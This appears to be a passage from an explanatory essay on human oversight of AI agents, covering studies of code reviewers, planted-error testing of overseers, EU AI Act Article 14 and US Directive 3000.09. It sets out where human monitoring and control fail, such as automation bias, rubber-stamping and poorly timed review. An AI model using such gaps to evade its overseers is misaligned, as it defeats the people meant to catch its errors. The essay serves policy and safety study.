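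None of this research tracks how many errors the same people miss over months of overseeing agents. The closest field data come from *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), which analysed 11,429 reviews of agent-written code on the code-sharing site GitHub by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes. The approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the second.

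This could mean that reviewers were growing careless, that the agents were improving, or that people were learning what to ask them for. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. A rate of 37% is still far from automatic approval. The reviewers' comments also stayed about as specific and as likely to ask for a change as before, although these measures exclude anyone who approved without commenting. Yu and colleagues did not count missed defects.

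Dissanayake's experiment supports one step of the argument, that skill matters. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. If using agents does wear down programming skill, reviews will probably get worse. But experience with agents had no detectable relation to how many defects people fixed. That is slight evidence against both the fear that agents make people worse reviewers and the hope that people get better with practice, but the experiment tested only 36 people at one point in time, so it can't settle how reviewing ability changes.

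The position paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The experiment gives the objection some support. After the first round, participants saw how their three programs had actually performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted in the second round and they understood the results better, though they checked no more often. But they had also practised, and had good reason to suspect hidden defects. At work, a reviewer seldom hears about a missed defect until it causes trouble, if at all.

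### Automatic tests and planted errors

A test that charges a member $50, refunds it and checks that the balance is zero will catch the refund defect every time, however tired or out of practice the reviewer is. Somebody has to think of the test, but only once, and it then checks every later change to the program for the same defect. This is a substantial counterargument to the argument about lost skill. The position paper also recommends automatic checks for properties that don't need human judgement, but argues that better tools alone probably can't make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or doesn't know the subject.

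The doubt is justified, because a test is only as good as its author's idea of what could go wrong. In Dissanayake's experiment, participants produced evidence that would have exposed the silent defect in only about half of the tasks. Asking the agent to write the tests saves effort, but an agent that has confused refunds with cancellations may well write a test that expects the wrong total. One of Dhanorkar's interviewees wanted people to review the tests and take full responsibility for them, and thought developers could then ignore the code. That seems too optimistic for requirements such as security or ease of maintenance, which are hard to test with a list of examples.

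Writing a test is still a better use of a reviewer's knowledge than skimming finished code. The reviewer can write the test before the agent starts, when there is no plausible answer to sway them. The laboratory could have caught the substituted fly by testing the agent's work on made-up data in which the flies differ widely. If one fly averages 2 millimetres a second and another averages 10, the right answer is 6, and an agent that lets either fly stand for both will get 2 or 10.

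The position paper suggests measuring how well a reviewer is doing by planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. Tests of the code don't measure this, and neither do confidence, activity or approval rates. Airport security staff are tested in a similar way, with images of dangerous objects added to X-rays of baggage. A reviewer who misses several planted errors might need a break, a different task or more training. The improvement in Dissanayake's second round suggests that the feedback may help too.

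The paper warns that this is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse in performance reviews. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A reviewer tested only on mistakes like the ignored refunds would score well but might still miss nearly every mistake like the merged classes.

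## Legal duties of human oversight

Human control is a duty in some settings, although programmers can mostly supervise their coding agents as they please and nobody has to test reviewers by planting errors. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human control of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and a US Defense Department policy, Directive 3000.09, requires it for weapons. The two hardly overlap, because the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Both are much more specific about what the overseer must be given than about how well the overseer must perform.

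### Article 14, clause by clause

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to read 500 applications for nursing jobs. The agent shortlists 20 people and drafts rejection emails to the other 480, including a qualified nurse whose foreign diploma it misread. Someone in the personnel office oversees the agent.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them in or specify them for the deployer (here, the hospital) to carry out. Under a separate article, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training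 and authority, so a trainee who isn't allowed to overrule the agent would not qualify.

The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Clause | What the provider must enable | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the agent sometimes misreads foreign diplomas, and look out for it |
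| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Remember how easy it is to accept a ranked list |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know what a score of 62 means |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Put the nurse on the shortlist |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Stop the emails before they go out |

Clause (b) is the weakest because it requires only awareness of automation bias, not resistance to it. The students in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flying task knew their computer aid could be wrong, but they usually followed it even when their gauges contradicted it.

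Clause (d) gives the overseer power, but only over the decisions they look at. An overseer who reads only the 20 shortlisted applications will never see the nurse's. The words "safe state" in clause (e) matter because a stopped machine can be in the way, as Waymo's cars were in the San Francisco blackout.

The fifth paragraph adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them wrongly confirms 20% of false matches (an invented figure) and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4% of them. If they look at the same blurred photograph with the same "98% match" beside it, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the share that both confirm could be close to 20%.

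The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This large exception covers the fields in which a false match could get someone arrested or turned away at a border.

### Which systems, and from when

As of December 2026, Article 14 doesn't yet apply to any system. Most of the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July, amended the Act. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two new dates:

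- 2 December 2027 for systems in the fields listed in the Act's Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, mentions biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, listed in Annex I.

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14 but narrowed what it will cover. AI in a product now counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so a function for convenience doesn't qualify. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that machinery also moved to Section B of Annex I, which leaves regulation to the laws for each kind of product. Cars were already in that section. Article 14 will therefore not apply directly to a robotaxi or a robot mower on either date.

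The Omnibus also softened a general duty on training. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, and now have to take measures to support its development. This duty is separate from the duty to give a high-risk system a competent overseer.

### AI agents under the Act

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act does not define "agent". An agent is an AI system like any other, so Article 14 covers it only if its intended use is high-risk. The paper classes an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk. For a coding agent, it lists transparency rules and possibly the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products, but not the high-risk rules. A customer service agent becomes high-risk if it feeds into decisions about credit or insurance.

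The classification therefore depends on what the agent is for, not on how much it can do unsupervised. A program that only ranks CVs needs an overseer under Article 14, while a coding agent that can delete a company's only copy of its data generally doesn't. This makes sense for a law concerned with people's rights and safety, but it means the law doesn't require most of the approval prompts that programmers see. The classification can also change after the sale. A hospital that uses a general office agent to screen job applicants may itself become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the provider's duties.

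Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems that people intend to leave largely alone. The Act was written before agents were in wide use, on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after its release. Nannini and colleagues go further, concluding that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. If they are right, adding staff to oversee such an agent would not make it legal. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, so providers had to work out for themselves how to comply.

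### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 is a Department of Defense policy, not an act of Congress. Its January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

That doesn't mean a human in the loop. A US Army colonel said in 2021 that the policy required a person in the decision cycle to authorize each engagement, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* replies that he was simply wrong. The directive distinguishes three kinds of weapon:

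- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but the operator can intervene and end the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- Any other autonomous weapon selects and engages targets after activation, with no requirement that anyone be able to intervene.

These correspond roughly to having a human in, on and out of the loop. When the human is out of the loop, a commander has to exercise judgement earlier, when deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon.

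Some of the requirements are concrete. The display must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the director made a fatal mistake about this. A weapon that can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request more input. The armed services must test weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and certify that operators have the training to exercise judgement.

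Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. But the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need, and some weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment. Patriot's automatic mode was built for this kind of defence. The exemption is understandable because these systems have to act fast, but it removes the extra review for the weapons whose operators have the least time to intervene.

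### What the directive leaves open

Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate level" of judgement is or who decides. The objection about who decides is slightly unfair, because for weapons that need the senior review, the directive names the officials who must verify that the design allows for judgement. But it gives them no clear standard for verifying this, so the requirement is easy to meet.

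The vagueness has some justification, because a crew shooting at an incoming missile has seconds, while a commander planning to bomb a building may have days. A single minimum would be either impossible for the crew to meet or far too lax for the commander. But the department could set different minimums for different kinds of weapon, which it hasn't done in the directive.

Human Rights Watch also noticed that "shall", which signals a legal obligation, had become "will". A Pentagon official said this followed the department's style guide and wasn't meant to change anything.

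The 2023 text may since have been replaced. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Defense Secretary with concerns about any revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. In July the update was still pending, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. Any version issued since then could differ from the 2023 text on all of these points.

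The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This definition covers noticing a problem and changing the outcome, but it doesn't address whether there is enough time to act after noticing the problem.

Congress may put part of the policy into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June that the Senate's draft defence bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft doesn't explain the phrase either.

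### Oversight and control

"Oversight" can mean two different jobs, which Manheim and Homewood (2025) propose separating in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They use "control" for work done before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. "Oversight" is then work done either afterwards or at the level of policy and management, which detects failures, corrects them, or gives people a reason to avoid the next one.

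Stopping the hospital's emails is control, whereas reading the log a week later and inviting the nurse to an interview after all is oversight. An alarm that alerts someone to an anomaly is also part of oversight, but it prevents harm only if that person has some means of control when it sounds.

Whether a person oversees a system or is part of its control depends partly on how one defines the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a worker who removes faulty products at the end of an automated production line. They accept that managers can define the system as the line alone, with the worker overseeing it from outside, or include the worker as part of its control, provided the managers document what the worker is supposed to achieve and how.

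Article 14 uses "human oversight" to cover both control, through the stop button, and later remedy, through the word "reverse" in clause (d). A provider could easily supply good logs and a slow way to correct mistakes, call that oversight, and leave the hospital unable to prevent them. A late remedy still helps with a job application but does very little for most uses of a weapon, so the directive's approvals and reviews can't replace the ability to end an engagement.

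To control a system, someone has to define in advance what it may not do or judge its actions as they happen. Defining limits in advance is hard for an agent that can do almost anything on a computer, and judging its actions is hard when it works faster than people can read. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person whose job is to approve decisions the computer has already made may provide only the appearance of oversight.

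### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green of the University of Michigan (not Marc Green, who analysed the Uber crash) thinks this is the usual result. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), he examined 41 policies and made two objections. The first is that people can't do what the policies expect, because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong and when to override it. The second is that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency that would hesitate to let a faulty algorithm decide who gets a benefit may go ahead if a human signs off on each decision, and that human may then take the blame, as Elish argued about safety drivers.

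Much evidence supports the first objection, including Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, but Yan's participants did well enough to show that it isn't equally true of every arrangement. The second objection is harder to test, because we rarely know what an agency would have done without the legal option of a human reviewer.

One reply is that, besides catching errors, a person is needed to answer for the decision and to hear complaints from whoever it affects. This is a good reply for the hospital. An overseer checking 480 rejections will probably miss one misread diploma, but if the nurse writes in with a copy, the same overseer can see the mistake in a minute. Other parts of EU law support this with rights to an explanation and to contest some automated decisions. But the chance to complain helps only people who suspect a mistake and bother to appeal, and it does nothing for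 someone a weapon has killed. Accountability can also go wrong, as Green fears, if the person who answers for a decision had no real chance of changing it.

The other reply is to keep the duty but tie it to tested performance. Green's own proposal is close to this. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that their form of human oversight works, with both subject to public review before adoption. The two rules offer a starting point, although neither sets a level of performance that oversight must reach. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. The directive requires reviewers to verify before fielding that interfaces and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgement.

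### What an inspector could test

| Condition | Article 14 | Directive 3000.09 | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Partly: the overseer can monitor for anomalies | Partly: the display gives feedback on the system's status | Plant known errors and count those the overseer catches |
| Understand it | Partly: the overseer knows the system's limits and can interpret its output | Partly: clear displays and training | Ask the overseer what went wrong and what the machine will do next |
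| Act before the harm is done | Only by implication, from "effectively" | For operator-supervised weapons, by definition | Time the overseer, and compare with the time until the harm |
| Change the outcome | Yes: override, reverse or stop | For operator-supervised weapons, yes; for other autonomous weapons, not after activation | Order a stop at awkward moments and see what state the machine ends up in |

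The last row is the easiest to inspect, since a stop button either works or doesn't, which may be why both rules describe that condition most clearly. The first row is much harder to inspect, because a display can report a system's status accurately and still show a missile that isn't there.

Suppose an inspector hides 40 wrongly rejected applicants among the hospital's usual applications, and the overseer finds 34 of them, or 85%. With so few cases, the overseer's true rate could plausibly be between about 71% and 93%. To be confident that the rate was at least 80%, the inspector would need to plant more errors, but that would make the test less like real work. The inspector would do better to spread the test over several months without announcing it.

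Checking the time condition requires only timing the process and honestly estimating when the harm occurs. If the agent sends its rejections an hour after ranking the applicants and the overseer reviews them once a day, the hospital fails this condition, however good its overseer is. Holding the emails for two days would fix this with almost no downside.

For most systems in Annex III, the provider assesses its own compliance before selling the system, and national authorities can check later. The Pentagon's reviewers work for the department that wants the weapon. Providers and Pentagon reviewers could run these tests, but both have reasons to accept a well-written manual and a working stop button instead.

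A pass would also apply only to the version tested. The directive requires further testing when a weapon's software changes, and the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Nannini and colleagues point out that it is unclear when an agent's expected adaptation becomes a substantial modification. If the hospital's agent gets a new model that reads diplomas perfectly but misjudges career breaks, the overseer will still be checking diplomas rather than career breaks.
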